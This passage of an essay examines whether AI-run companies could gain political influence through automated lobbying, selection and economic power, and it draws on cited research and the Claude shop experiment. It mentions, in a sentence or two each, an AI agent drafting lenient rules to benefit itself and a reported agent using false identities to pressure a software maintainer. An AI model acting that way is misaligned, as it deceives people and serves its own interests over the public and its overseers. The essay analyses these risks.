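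Kolt also describes how an agent could get favorable rules without lobbying. Some governments have begun to draft laws with AI, and an agent given that job could write lenient rules on cryptocurrency, for example, to make it easier for itself and other agents to do business online. It wouldn't need false names or a lobbyist, because officials would have asked it to do the drafting.

### How far AI-run businesses have got

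AI-run businesses still depend heavily on people. In an example that Kolt presents as already happening, a startup founder uses AI agents instead of employees. One agent does market research, another builds a prototype and a third prepares a pitch for investors. But the founder chose the business, instructed the agents and received their results, so this is closer to a person using very productive software than to an organization that sustains itself.

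In 2025, the AI company Anthropic worked with Andon Labs to have its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people stocked the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into discounts and Claude sold some goods for less than they had cost. The shop did better later that year with newer models and better tools, but it still needed human help. If customers can talk an AI-run business into giving away stock, it probably wouldn't negotiate very well with a regulator.

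AI systems have improved quickly since then, so the shop is weak evidence about what a current model could do. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) still describes AI agents as at an early stage of deployment, and capable ones as difficult to use without specialist knowledge.

No published case appears to involve an AI-run company that decided on its own to comment on a rule or lobby an official. But in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on an AI agent that used false identities to pressure a software maintainer.

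### Variation, copying and survival

Lobbying by software would spread only if companies underwent selection, the process that drives evolution in living things. One company's success at it would not be enough. Some companies must lobby by software and others not, new companies must copy the practices of existing ones, and the companies that lobby this way must last longer because they do. If all three conditions hold, the practice becomes more common without anyone planning it.

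Differences in survival alone would make automated lobbying more common only slowly. Suppose that 10 percent of AI-run companies use it and that, without successful lobbying, every company has a 10 percent risk of failing each year. Suppose also that lobbying succeeds each year for one in ten of the companies that try it and halves their risk for that year, which probably overstates its benefit. The average annual risk for companies that lobby is then 9.5 percent. After ten years, they make up 10.5 percent of the survivors, up from 10 percent.

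Copying could have a much larger effect. If imitation by founders made the number of companies that lobby grow 20 percent a year faster than the number that don't, the share that lobby would be about 41 percent after ten years. AI-run companies should be unusually easy to copy because their owners can duplicate their software, instructions and records exactly, which a rival can't do with another firm's lobbyists and their habits. A founder who copied a successful company whole would also copy its lobbying, so the practice could spread even if it had never changed a rule or contributed to the company's success.

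However, AI-run companies may vary little in whether they lobby. Kolt expects the AI agents that draft and interpret law to rely on a handful of underlying models, which would make their behavior highly correlated. If the same is true of AI-run companies, almost all of them might lobby, or almost none, and lobbying could not explain why some outlived others.

Free riding also weakens selection for lobbying. A rule that made it easier for AI-run companies to open bank accounts would help all of them, including those that had never lobbied. Selection would favor lobbying more strongly if it won something for one company alone, such as a contract, a permit or an exemption. Governments often grant these after direct contact between applicants and officials, so personal ties probably matter more there. An owner with thousands of AI-run companies would have a better reason to lobby for general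 rules, since its own companies might get most of the benefit.

### Weaker human control, and what limits it

The most convincing case for concern rests on economic power rather than fake letters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how economic power becomes political power through lobbying, campaign donations and sometimes corruption. It adds that politicians may favor powerful industries even without such pressure, because their constituents' prosperity depends on those industries. If AI-run companies came to pay a large share of a state's taxes, its governor would want to protect them whether or not they lobbied. Their lack of employees would then be less of a handicap, although voters who had lost jobs to them might oppose that protection.

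People may also lobby on behalf of AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and perhaps to use their own systems to persuade the public, and he cites a case in which one apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked critics. Although Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, he classifies the companies' influence as reversible. But he thinks it could deepen society's dependence on AI, which he considers difficult to reverse. Humans run these companies, but if they win looser rules for AI in general, AI-run organizations would benefit without having lobbied.

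Opponents can use the same tools, which limits what any one organization can gain. A company that files a hundred AI-written comments may face a hundred from a competitor, and the agency can have a model check both sets for mistakes. Sharp and colleagues warn that well-funded groups could overwhelm public consultations with large numbers of agents, but they also think citizens and grassroots groups could use agents to draft proposals and run campaigns they could not otherwise afford. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, likewise argue that AI can serve or harm the public interest, depending on how democracies build it into government. According to research Sharp and colleagues cite, adding more agents brings sharply diminishing returns when the agents are very similar. The same is probably true of comments, since the hundredth from one model is likely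 to repeat earlier ones.

Even if everyone had the same AI tools, though, some would still have more influence than others. Nearly 90 percent of federal lobbying in the United States serves corporate interests, according to *How AI Could Write Our Laws*. If everyone can write an excellent comment, money and access matter more, and large companies have the most of both. That is why Sanders and Schneier thought in 2023 that AI lobbying would probably make powerful groups more powerful. This would hurt citizens' groups, as well as a new AI-run company trying to change a rule that an established industry wanted to keep.

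Such a company would probably have its best chance with an obscure technical rule. Most federal dockets receive only a few comments, so it might face no opposition. It could watch every docket for clauses that affected its costs, then file an accurate comment under its own name, suggesting new wording that the agency could adopt without giving up its policy. This is legal, and ordinary companies often do it. If the clause mattered enough, the change might keep the company in business, and agency staff might not know that no person had been involved.
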